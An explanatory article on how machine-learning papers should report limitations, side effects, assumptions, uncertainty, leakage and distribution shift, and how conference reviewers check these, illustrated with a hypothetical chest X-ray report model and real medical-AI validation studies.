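# Reporting limitations and side effects in machine-learning papers, and how reviewers check them

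## What are limitations and side effects in a machine-learning paper, and who checks them?

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers in the field publish mainly at large yearly conferences, and a typical paper presents a method, a test and a score. Anyone who wants to use the score also needs to know the work's limitations, which are the conditions where the score stops holding, and its side effects, which are the harms the work could do.

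Authors describe limitations in a limitations section, and the possible effects of the research on society, good and bad, in a broader impact statement. Many conferences also ask authors to complete a checklist when they submit the paper, answering a fixed set of questions with yes, no or not applicable.

To illustrate the terms, suppose a team publishes a paper on a model it built to draft chest X-ray reports. The team tested the model on 400 scans from one hospital, and radiologists (the doctors who interpret medical images) accepted 368 of the drafts, or 92%.

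### Limitations, side effects and their neighbours

A limitation is a feature of a study that narrows what its results show or where they apply. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, an interview study of machine-learning researchers, define it similarly, as a drawback in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. The obvious limitation of the X-ray paper is that it tested at only one hospital, which is a normal way to begin. The 92% depends on that hospital's scanners, its patients and its radiologists' habits, and another hospital could get a quite different figure.

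A side effect is a harm or other unintended consequence for people or society that the work, or a system built on it, could cause, including through misuse. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, uses the phrase more narrowly. Its code of ethics lists "side effects" next to direct application and misuse as ways a technology can hurt people (NeurIPS, 2026). The definition used here covers all three. In the guidance to its checklist, NeurIPS suggests looking for such harms by imagining the system working properly, then giving wrong results in its intended use, and then being misused. With a system that drafts radiology reports, for example, trainees who always start from a draft might never learn to write a report from scratch, a busy doctor might sign a draft that misses a collapsed lung, and somebody might generate fake reports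 to support insurance claims.

The same fact can lead to both a limitation and a side effect. If the 400 scans include no children, the paper has a limitation, because the 92% does not cover them. If a hospital uses the model on children anyway, any worse reports they get as a result are a side effect.

Authors should fix an error, not just disclose it as a limitation. If the team's script counted blank drafts as accepted, the 92% is wrong, and mentioning the problem in a limitations section doesn't correct it. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the shared reviewing service of the main conferences on natural language processing, gives its reviewers a list of such faults to watch for, including presenting the best results out of an unknown number of trials.

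Reviewers may also ask for experiments that a paper's claims don't require. A reviewer of the X-ray paper might ask the team to try the model on knees as well, which would be interesting, but the team said nothing about knees. Under ARR's rule, authors need enough evidence for the claim they make, and reviewers should list anything beyond that as a suggestion, not a reason to reject. An area chair (the senior reviewer who oversees a paper's reviews and recommends a decision) complains in *Meta-Reviewing for ACL-ARR (EMNLP)* that reviewers tend to conflate weaknesses with requests, suggestions and clarifications.

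Whether a missing experiment counts against a paper depends on what the paper claims. The X-ray team, for example, did not test its model at a second hospital. If the team claims only that the model did well at one hospital, the missing test is a limitation, and stating it is enough. But it is a fault if the team claims that the model is ready for hospitals in general, because results from one hospital don't support that claim. The team can fix this by running the test or claiming less.

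Finally, future work is a plan. "We will extend the model to CT scans" doesn't help a reader judge how far to trust the 92%. Plans and limitations get confused in sentences like "we leave other hospitals to future work", which state a limitation as a plan, and a hurried reader may miss it. One researcher whom Smith and colleagues interviewed objected to this habit, saying that a limitations section should not be a list of things the authors could have done or want to do next.

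With the terms in place, here is what the X-ray team might have to disclose as limitations:

- All 400 scans come from one hospital, so the acceptance rate elsewhere is unknown.
- With only 400 scans, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 94%.
- "Accepted" could mean signed as it stood or signed after small corrections.
- A radiologist's acceptance does not prove that the report was right.
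- Radiologists who read the draft first may overlook whatever is missing from it.
- The 32 rejected drafts could contain anything from clumsy wording to a missed tumour.
- The test may include few children, bedside scans or rare diseases.
- The model's training data may already contain some of the test reports (test contamination), which would inflate the score.

And as side effects:

- Tired doctors may sign drafts that are wrong.
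- Some groups of patients may get worse reports than others.
- The model may reproduce private details from the patient reports in its training data.
- Somebody could use the model to forge medical reports.

A real paper would not need all of these at equal length, and some might not apply. The team can explain what "accepted" means in one sentence of the methods section.

### Three readers

Disclosing limitations helps other researchers build on the work. If a second group tests its own model on scans from an emergency department and gets 85%, it cannot tell whether its model is worse or its scans are harder unless it knows which scans the first team left out. Disclosure also helps researchers avoid repeating failed experiments, which one researcher in the *REAL ML* interviews often wished to know about when reading papers.

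A hospital manager who is thinking of installing the model has more at stake. At a hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day, a 92% acceptance rate means radiologists throw out about 16 drafts a day, which may be tolerable. But this estimate holds only if the acceptance rate is the same at that hospital as it was in the test. A difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift, and the manager can only look for one if the paper describes its scans and patients. The 400-scan test also left some things unmeasured, such as how many accepted drafts were wrong.

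The reviewer has to decide whether the evidence supports the claims, relying almost entirely on what the authors wrote. NeurIPS's quality criteria include whether authors are "careful and honest" about the strengths and weaknesses of their work. Unlike the other readers, the reviewer can reject the paper, so authors may see a risk in disclosing a limitation that the hospital manager would find useful. Much of the design of conference review is an attempt to deal with this problem.

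### From submission to publication

Conferences review papers on a fixed calendar. The table shows the NeurIPS calendar for 2026. The reviewing dates are those NeurIPS published for its evaluations and datasets track, which kept the same timetable as the main track.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Authors submit the full paper | 6 May |
| Reviewers write their reviews | 29 May to 25 June |
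| Ethics reviewers read flagged papers | 6 to 20 July, late requests until 13 August |
| Area chairs write a first meta-review | 13 to 22 July |
| Authors see the reviews | 22 July |
| Authors, reviewers and area chair discuss | 27 July to 3 August |
| Reviewers and area chair discuss without the authors | 3 to 10 August |
| Authors learn the decision | 24 September |

If the X-ray team had entered this round, its paper could have run to nine pages, not counting the references, any appendices and the checklist. The NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions, including one on limitations and one on effects on society. The team would have had to justify each answer in a sentence or two.

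A paper next goes through desk checks and can be desk-rejected, meaning rejected for breaking a submission rule without a decision on its scientific merit. At NeurIPS a missing checklist is enough for desk rejection, and at ACL Rolling Review (ARR) a missing limitations section can have the same result. ARR allows only discussion in that section, with no new experiments, figures or analysis. The section does not count towards the page limit, so authors would otherwise have extra space for results. Desk rejection is not very common. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and ICLR (2026) reports 779 desk rejections, or 4%, a relatively high rate that it attributes partly to a search for references to nonexistent publications. A desk check can establish only that a limitations section is present, and reviewers judge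 its quality.

Reviewers are researchers in the field who do not know whose paper they are reading. Each one scores the paper, writes comments and, at NeurIPS, answers whether the authors have adequately addressed the limitations and implications of their work. They are under growing pressure. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 17,087 submissions, up from 10,518 in January, while the number of qualified area chairs rose from 1,415 to 1,424. That makes 12 papers per area chair, up from about seven. ARR responded by lowering the qualifications for reviewers and giving more reviewing to authors with several submissions, and it admitted that the quality of review might suffer. Overloaded reviewers presumably miss subtle omissions first, though the letter has no data on that.

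The area chair reads the paper and its reviews, then writes a meta-review that weighs the reviewers' points against each other. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) introduced a trial in which the area chair writes a first version before the authors reply. This version names the questions on which acceptance depends and the requests the authors can ignore, such as unreasonable demands for more experiments. Here the area chair should use their authority to distinguish a fault in the X-ray paper from a reviewer's wish for knee X-rays.

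A reviewer or area chair who suspects a serious ethical problem can send the paper for an additional review by people with expertise in ethics. For the X-ray paper, the concern might be whether patients agreed to the use of their scans. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Ethics reviewers take up to five papers each, comment on risks and recommend ways to reduce them, but they cannot reject papers. The program chairs, who run the whole selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. They rarely do, and in past cases they invited the authors to revise and resubmit. Most papers never go through ethics review, so only the ordinary reviewers check them for side effects.

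The authors then reply to the reviews. They may explain, argue and report new results, but NeurIPS does not let them upload a revised paper and bases its decision on the original submission. If a reviewer points out that the X-ray team never mentioned children, the team can promise to add a sentence. They would add it after acceptance, when authors get one more page and NeurIPS expects them to work the reviewers' comments into the final version.

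After a last discussion without the authors, the area chair recommends acceptance or rejection and discusses the recommendation with a senior area chair, who then discusses it with the program chairs. According to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions to its main track, or 24.5%. ICLR reports a rate of 27.4% for 2026, but that is a share of all submissions, including the 5,042 that authors withdrew. Among papers that received a decision, the rate was 39%.

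When NeurIPS accepts a paper, it publishes the checklist with the final version and makes the reviews, meta-reviews and discussion public without the reviewers' names. Anyone can therefore compare the limitations that reviewers raised with those in the final version. Ethics reviews stay private unless the authors release them.

A medical journal would handle the X-ray paper differently. An editor decides whether to publish it, with advice from outside experts and often from a statistical reviewer, who might ask how the team settled on 400 scans and whether the same patient appears twice. There is no common deadline, and the editor can send the paper back for revision more than once and require a missing limitation to be added before publication. NeurIPS makes its decision before the final text exists. Some journals also tell authors how to report limitations. Smith and colleagues note that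 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* advises authors to address them in the discussion section.

Many medical journals also expect authors to follow a reporting guideline, which is a list, agreed by experts, of what a report of a given type of study must contain. The guidelines often come with worked examples. *17b. Limitations*, from the EQUATOR Network, which promotes such guidelines in health research, includes one from a study of inflammation and the heart. The researchers write that their method cannot separate direct effects on the heart from indirect effects through inflammation in the rest of the body, so readers learn which conclusion the experiment does not support and why.

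## How should a paper state its assumptions and the reach of its claims?

Every result depends on assumptions, and many limitations are assumptions that might be wrong. A useful disclosure identifies the assumption behind a result and describes what happens to the result if that assumption is false. Researchers often struggle to write one, and Smith and colleagues studied why while developing REAL ML, a set of guided activities for finding and describing a paper's limitations.

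### Why limitations are hard to recognise and state

The study had 30 participants and three stages. The team first interviewed 20 machine-learning researchers for about 50 minutes each. Each searched a paper they had already made public for limitations, using the latest version of the tool, which the team kept revising. Six researchers with expertise in neighbouring fields, such as psychology and research ethics, then commented on the tool, because they might notice habits that machine-learning researchers take for granted. Finally, four machine-learning researchers tried a near-final version without help, on papers they had not yet submitted, and answered a survey.

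The participants didn't agree on what a limitation is. Some thought all research has limitations, while others saw them as a sign of bad research. Junior researchers had the most trouble recognising them. Few published papers discuss limitations, so these researchers had to learn from their supervisors, and two recalled that their supervisors had told them they listed too many. Senior researchers were more confident, perhaps too confident. Two with more than five years' experience reported no difficulty, yet could describe limitations only in broad terms like "lack of generalizability" or "lack of robustness".

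More than half of the participants mentioned the fear that reviewers would reject papers for the limitations they disclosed, and one participant listed no more than three or four per paper, partly for this reason. Page limits forced authors to choose which limitations to include, but they had no agreed way to rank them by severity. Some also worried about boring readers with problems that most machine-learning papers share.

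Smith and colleagues recruited largely through social media and their own contacts, and warn that their participants may have been unusually open to discussing limitations. If so, the typical researcher probably finds discussing them harder.

### The REAL ML activities

The tool has four activities, which take nearly two hours for a paper with a few limitations.

| Activity | Time | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
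| Sources and types | 15 minutes | Think about where limitations could have come from |
| Recognise | 30 minutes | List the limitations, with the type and source of each |
| Explore | 10 minutes per limitation | Consider alternatives and what readers need to know |
| Articulate | 25 minutes | Draft the limitations section |

Researchers using the tool start with the sources of limitations. Some are constraints outside their control, such as too little money or no access to better data, and others are unforeseen problems, such as failed experiments. The rest are the researchers' own decisions, and the tool lists nine points where these arise, from the make-up of the team to the choice of metrics. Researchers then see a list of seven types of limitation. When Smith and colleagues tried showing the types first, participants fixated on the examples instead of thinking about their own work.

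The types are:

- fidelity (how well the study matches the real problem)
- generalizability
- robustness to small changes in assumptions
- reproducibility
- resource requirements
- tensions between values, such as accuracy and privacy
- vulnerability to mistakes and misuse

In the next two activities, researchers fill in a worksheet. The team with the X-ray model might write "all scans come from one hospital", mark the type as generalizability and give the source as lack of access to other hospitals' data. Under alternatives, the team might list a public collection of scans it could have used, though the reports in that collection follow another country's style. In the last column, which is for what reviewers, other researchers, practitioners and people affected by the system should know, the team could advise hospitals to test the model themselves before using it.

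The guide recommends marking speculation as speculation in the draft. If space is short, authors should prioritize the limitations that most affect the validity of their findings, and can move the rest to an appendix. Smith and colleagues offer the guide and an editable worksheet as free downloads.

All four survey participants said the tool left them better prepared to write about their limitations. This is weak evidence because the participants came from the developers' institutions and immediate collaborators, and the study did not test whether the tool leads to better limitations sections.

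The final version of the tool also gives little space to testing. Early versions, adapted from a procedure for medical studies, asked how researchers had reduced the impact of each limitation. The team gave these questions less prominence so that researchers who had taken no such steps could still take part. This makes the tool easier to use, but readers need to know whether anyone checked the impact of the limitations.

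### The four parts of a full disclosure

The guidance to ACL Rolling Review's checklist asks authors to point out strong assumptions, consider how these might fail in practice, explain what failure would mean for the results, and report how robust the results are. A full disclosure covers all four points. If the authors did nothing to test an assumption, that is still worth reporting.

The guidance names several mathematical assumptions. Data points are independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict another, which is rarely true of two scans of the same patient. A setting is noiseless if its measurements contain no errors. That assumption fails if a radiologist might reject a draft on Monday that they would have accepted on Friday. A model is well specified if it can represent the true relationship. Suppose the X-ray team fits a straight line to show how acceptance of the drafts changes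 with patients' age, but the drafts are worst for babies and the very old. A straight line can't represent that pattern, no matter how many scans the team collects.

In a theory example from the REAL ML worksheet, a method learns from the predictions of several experts and has a proven limit on its regret, which is how far it falls behind the best expert. The proof assumes that every expert makes a prediction every time. Real experts are sometimes unavailable, in which case the guarantee no longer holds and regret would probably rise. The example stops there, but researchers could complete it by deleting a tenth of the predictions at random and measuring the regret, or by proving a weaker guarantee that allows for missing predictions.

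NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise theory papers for lacking experiments. Reviewers there should judge assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. A strong assumption can therefore be acceptable in the first proof of its kind, but the paper still needs to state it.

### Small test sets and few runs

The X-ray model's 92% acceptance rate is an estimate from 400 scans, and another 400 would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way of putting a range around a proportion. For an observed proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

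$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 400, the Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 94%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which ACL Rolling Review suggests, is almost the same. If radiologists had accepted 46 of 50 drafts, which is also 92%, the Wilson interval would run from 81% to 97%.

Suppose a second radiologist searches all 400 drafts for dangerous errors, such as a missed collapsed lung, and finds none. The model may still make such errors. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none in 400 scans is (1 − *r*)^400, which stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 0.75%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit on the error rate by dividing 3 by the number of cases. At a hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day, a rate of 0.75% would mean three dangerous drafts every two days. To lower the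 limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 scans without a dangerous error.

Both calculations assume independent scans. If the 400 scans came from 200 patients with two scans each, and a patient's two drafts always succeeded or failed together, the team would have only 200 independent results. The interval would widen to 87–95%, and the limit on dangerous errors would double to 1.5%.

The intervals also don't include variation between training runs. Training usually involves random choices, so a second run produces a somewhat different model, which may score differently. ACL Rolling Review asks authors to say whether a figure comes from a single run, an average of several runs or the best of several.

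Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, criticises the growing number of statistical demands in the NeurIPS checklist. He objects less to the single line on error bars in the 2021 version, because checking whether a randomised method gives stable results is worthwhile. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, also doubt significance tests. They note that a valid test is often unknown and prefer estimates of uncertainty to tests alone. Recht's complaint has little force for the X-ray paper, where an interval takes half a line and gives a hospital information it needs.

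The team could write:

> Our interval of 89% to 94% assumes that the 400 verdicts are independent. Each scan comes from a different patient, but only five radiologists judged the drafts, 80 each. One strict radiologist could therefore affect 80 verdicts, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The radiologists accepted between 71 and 76 drafts each, about the spread we would expect by chance. We trained the model only once, so we do not know how much the result varies between runs.

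### Whether the score measures the thing claimed

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. REFORMS includes an item on the outcome variable, the quantity a model predicts or estimates, because this quantity usually stands in for something researchers cannot observe directly. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of using school grades to represent academic performance. Authors should describe exactly how they measured the outcome and where that measure might differ from what they care about.

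The choice of metric matters too, so REFORMS has authors justify their metric for the task. If 20 of the 400 patients have a collapsed lung, a program that never reports one is right about collapsed lungs in 95% of scans, though it is useless for finding them.

In the X-ray paper, acceptance stands in for correctness. A fuller disclosure might read:

> We treat a draft as good if a radiologist accepts it. But a radiologist who reads the draft first may overlook whatever it omits, and our 92% would then overstate how many drafts are correct. We chose 100 accepted drafts at random and asked two other radiologists to report on the scans without seeing the drafts. In six cases they listed a finding that the draft lacked, though none of these findings was dangerous.

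The estimate of six in 100 has a wide interval, about 3% to 12%. If 6% is right, only about 86% of all drafts were both accepted and complete. A hospital might care more about that figure than about the 92%, and the team found it only by testing its assumption.

### Leakage

Leakage happens when a model's training data or inputs contain information about the right answers that the model would not have in real use, which usually makes its score too high. Kapoor and colleagues describe a sepsis-prediction model that the American company Epic released to hospitals across the country. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics. Doctors typically prescribe these after diagnosing sepsis, so the input partly revealed the diagnosis.

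Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their online running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Two radiology reviews on the list found problems in 16 of 62 papers and 39 of 50. The list contains only reviews that found errors, so these numbers don't give the share of all papers with leakage. But most reviewers in the 2023 survey read papers without checking the code, so they probably missed some cases.

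Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage:

- Researchers test the model on the data they trained it on.
- They process the training and test data together, for example when filling in missing values.
- They use the test data to choose the model's inputs.
- The same item appears in both training and test data.
- An input gives away the answer, as with the antibiotics.
- A model that predicts the future trains on data from later than the test.
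- Training and test data come from the same people, although the claim is about new people.
- The test data are a biased sample of the population that the claim covers.

The last type makes this definition broad. It would include testing at one hospital and claiming success at others, a case of distribution shift, even if no test data reached the training set.

Processing errors can be easy to make. Researchers predicting premature birth have few cases to learn from, so they often add copies or artificial variants of them. If they do this before splitting the data, near-copies of the same case end up in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that found this error had inflated results in 21 papers.

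REFORMS has three items on leakage. Authors should show that they used only training data when processing the data and building the model. They should explain how they handled duplicates and related samples, for instance by keeping all of a patient's scans on one side of the split. They should also justify that each input would legitimately be available to the model in use. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on the full checklist of 32 items. Authors and reviewers can decide which items are relevant. The checklist is meant for papers that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, so a typical NeurIPS paper on a new method falls outside its scope, although parts of the checklist may still help.

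Written assurances can't establish that a paper's results are free of errors. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers in top political science journals that had found complex models better at predicting civil wars than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage, and once it was corrected, the complex models were no longer substantively better. Nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a form with 21 questions about how they avoided leakage, but checking the answers requires the code and data.

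A team that finds leakage should correct the result. What belongs in the paper is the assumption that none remains:

> We assume that no test patient's scans or reports reached our training data. Patients return to the hospital, and a model trained on a patient's earlier report could repeat it. Acceptance would then be lower for new patients. We split the data by patient before processing it, and we found no overlap when we searched for matching names, birth dates and images. Another company trained our base language model, and we could not check its training data for test contamination.

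### Assumptions that authors leave unstated

The assumptions so far concern how the team ran and measured its test. The position paper *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers think of rigour mainly as the correct use of methods and so neglect the choices that come before and after. It calls on authors to state and justify their choices in six areas: background knowledge, norms and values, concepts, methods, and the reporting and interpretation of findings.

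Research that tries to predict criminality or sexual orientation from photographs of faces shows why a paper should state its assumptions. Such a paper may have a large test set, narrow confidence intervals and no data leakage, but it still assumes that appearance reveals character, an old pseudoscientific idea with no sound evidence behind it. If authors had to state and defend that assumption, reviewers could object to it.

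Researchers may disagree about the meaning of a term without noticing. Olteanu and colleagues observe that "hallucination" can refer to a model's nonsense, its factual errors, or statements absent from its input or its training data. If a paper reports a hallucination rate without defining the term, readers have to guess what was counted. The X-ray paper probably also makes an unstated assumption that drafts save radiologists time. Correcting a draft could take longer than dictating a report from scratch, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure how long either takes.

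Olteanu and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that sound methods are enough, and they reply that sound methods did not prevent the research on faces. The second is that such questions belong to experts in other fields. They welcome those experts' help, but point out that anyone who picks a problem and defines its terms has already made choices of this kind. The third is that all this is just a new name for validity, which is whether a study supports its conclusions. They reply that some problems come earlier, as when a system accurately measures a definition that people have good reason to dispute.

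The second reply is convincing, but it doesn't settle how many of these choices belong in a nine-page paper. Researchers may also leave out choices they made carefully. Olteanu and colleagues themselves cite a hypothesis that researchers in fields with firm shared standards follow good practice more often but report it less. A reasonable rule is to state an assumption if an informed reader might reject it, or if the result would change without it. *Rigor in AI* offers arguments and examples but doesn't test whether stating more assumptions improves research.

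Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different division, into conceptual, epistemic and operational rigour. Nguyen mentions Olteanu and colleagues' earlier paper only in a footnote, as an alternative aimed at responsible research practices, so the new division is not a rebuttal. For Olteanu and colleagues, "epistemic rigour" concerns background knowledge, whereas Nguyen uses the term for proofs, controlled experiments and reproducibility. Nguyen attributes much of AI's rapid progress to operational rigour, or getting systems to perform reliably, often without understanding why they work. That may explain why researchers have felt little pressure to spell out their assumptions. Nguyen still wants them to be clear about the assumptions behind a conclusion and how far it extends, so the two papers largely agree on disclosure.

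### Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers can make a narrow or a broad claim from the same benchmark score. Olteanu and colleagues discuss a system that does well on a mathematics benchmark. Its developers could say that it accurately solves linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The broader claim may be true, but it needs evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning and that its questions are hard enough.

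REFORMS has authors name the population that their claim covers and the contexts where they do not expect it to hold. Limitations sections often contain something much vaguer, such as:

> Our model may not generalise to all settings.

This is true of every model and helps nobody. The X-ray team could replace it with:

> We assume that patients can stand for the X-ray, as all 400 in our test did. Hospitals often scan very sick patients in bed, and those images are harder to interpret. We expect radiologists to accept fewer drafts for these scans, but we tested none and advise against using the model on them.

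The abstract has to change too, because many readers see nothing else. Smith and colleagues note that some biomedical journals require limitations to appear there. Suppose the X-ray team's abstract began like this:

> We present a model that writes chest X-ray reports as well as a radiologist and is ready for use in hospitals.

The team never compared the drafts with reports of the same scans that radiologists wrote in their normal work, and it tested at only one hospital. It can support this:

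> At one hospital, radiologists accepted 368 of 400 chest X-ray reports drafted by our model (92%, 95% interval 89% to 94%), some after small corrections. All patients were adults who could stand. We did not test the model at other hospitals.

The NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *paper information checklist*, lets authors mention aspirational goals as motivation if they make clear that the paper does not achieve them. The team can therefore say in the introduction that it hopes to help hospitals everywhere.

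## How should a paper report that results may not hold on other data?

The X-ray team warned hospitals not to use its model on patients too sick to stand, because it had not tested the model on any such patients. This is a warning about distribution shift. Different kinds of shift have different remedies, so a hospital needs to know which kind it faces.

A drafted report can go wrong in too many ways to show this clearly. A simpler example is a detector that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

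### Three forms of distribution shift

Let *x* be the image and *y* the diagnosis, collapsed lung or not. The probability of meeting a given image together with a given diagnosis splits up in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, classify shifts by which of these factors differs between one setting and another. The main forms are:

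- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, $p(x)$, while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A hospital with older scanners gets grainier images, but the same signs still mean a collapsed lung.
- Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, $p(y)$, while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Collapsed lungs are far more common in a trauma unit than at a clinic that X-rays job applicants, even if they look alike in both.
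- Concept shift is a change in the relation between the two, $p(y \mid x)$. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, give the example of patchy shadows on a chest X-ray that might have counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 afterwards.

Under covariate shift, the relationship between image and diagnosis stays the same, but a model may have learned it badly for images that were rare in its training data. A hospital can often correct for label shift by calculation if it knows its own rate of disease. Abdelsamea and colleagues consider concept shift the most severe, because what the model learned is no longer true. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, see no clear solution other than tedious relabelling when hospitals label the same image differently.

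The forms overlap. By Bayes' rule, a change in $p(y)$ also changes $p(y \mid x)$. For example, a faint line on the image is more likely to be a collapsed lung in a trauma unit, where collapsed lungs are more common. The names also vary, and Castro and colleagues use "population shift" and "prevalence shift" for roughly the first two forms. Authors who write "our patients were mostly under 50" will help more readers than authors who only name a category.

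### How many alarms are right

Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90% of patients with a collapsed lung. Its specificity is also 90%, so it stays silent for 90% of everyone else. The authors tested it in a trauma unit where 20% of patients had a collapsed lung, and a hospital where 2% do is thinking of buying it. For 1,000 patients at each:

| | 20% ill | 2% ill |
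| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a collapsed lung | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (90% of these) | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without one | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of these) | 80 | 98 |
| All alarms | 260 | 116 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180/260 = 69% | 18/116 = 16% |

In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share *π* of patients who are ill, the share of alarms that are right (the positive predictive value) is

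$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

The detector is the same in both columns. At the second hospital about five alarms in six are false, and doctors might start to ignore them. The authors could have prevented the surprise with a few sentences:

> In our test, 20% of patients had a collapsed lung and 69% of alarms were correct. At a hospital where 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, we expect only about 16% of alarms to be correct, if sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. Hospitals should repeat this calculation with their own rate of collapsed lung before they decide who will respond to the alarms.

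The 16% figure assumes that $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. A clinic that sees few collapsed lungs probably also sees smaller ones, which are harder to spot. In that case $p(x \mid y)$ changes too, and 16% is optimistic.

Real detectors have the same problem. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that 40–50% of the software's alerts are false among unselected emergency patients. A detector can also look better than it is when the disease is rare. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* discusses a sample of 346 patients, only four of whom had a collapsed lung. The software missed one of the four, yet 99.7% of the patients it cleared really had no collapsed lung. If it had cleared every patient, that figure would still have been 98.8%.

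### What happened when models moved

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers and set the alarm thresholds using chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then ran both classifiers on 720 scans from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For one classifier, the average AUROC over the eight findings shared with Stanford fell only slightly, from 0.857 to 0.824. But at the NIH thresholds, its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1% (1 of 121 scans). The classifier still ranked those scans above most others, but nearly all scored below the threshold. A paper that reported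 only the AUROC would not have shown this drop in sensitivity.

Other results improved. The second classifier's sensitivity for partly collapsed lung tissue rose from 50% to 70% at Stanford. Both classifiers had a higher average AUROC in Hanoi than at the NIH, perhaps because the Hanoi labels were cleaner.

Chapagai and colleagues describe their data well enough to show how much changed between the NIH and Stanford scans. The median age rose from 48 to 62, and the share of scans showing fluid in the lungs rose from 2% to 17%. The NIH labels came from the text of radiologists' reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford scans. Inputs, disease rates and labelling all differed, so we can't tell from the study how much each contributed. The researchers also tested a popular safeguard, heatmaps of the image regions that drove a decision. Adding a measure of these heatmaps to the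 model's confidence barely helped to identify wrong decisions, and sometimes made them harder to identify.

By contrast, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models moved between public X-ray datasets typically kept their sensitivity but lost specificity, so they raised more false alarms. The size of the loss depended more on the pair of datasets than on the type of model, so authors can't predict from a model's design how it will perform on other data.

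External validation means testing a model on data from a place, time or population that its developers did not use to build it. The best-known failure is Epic's sepsis model, which used antibiotics as an input that partly revealed the diagnosis. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on records of nearly 40,000 hospital stays. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, they found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

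Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and dropped alerts that came after doctors had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition he considered imprecise. A hospital that compared only the AUROCs would have missed the problem.

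Epic has since released a second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own past patients. It beat the old version everywhere, but the results still varied:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
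| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis rate among patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were right less often than those at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds don't transfer either. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

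The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the 0.82 does not measure how well the model performs on them.

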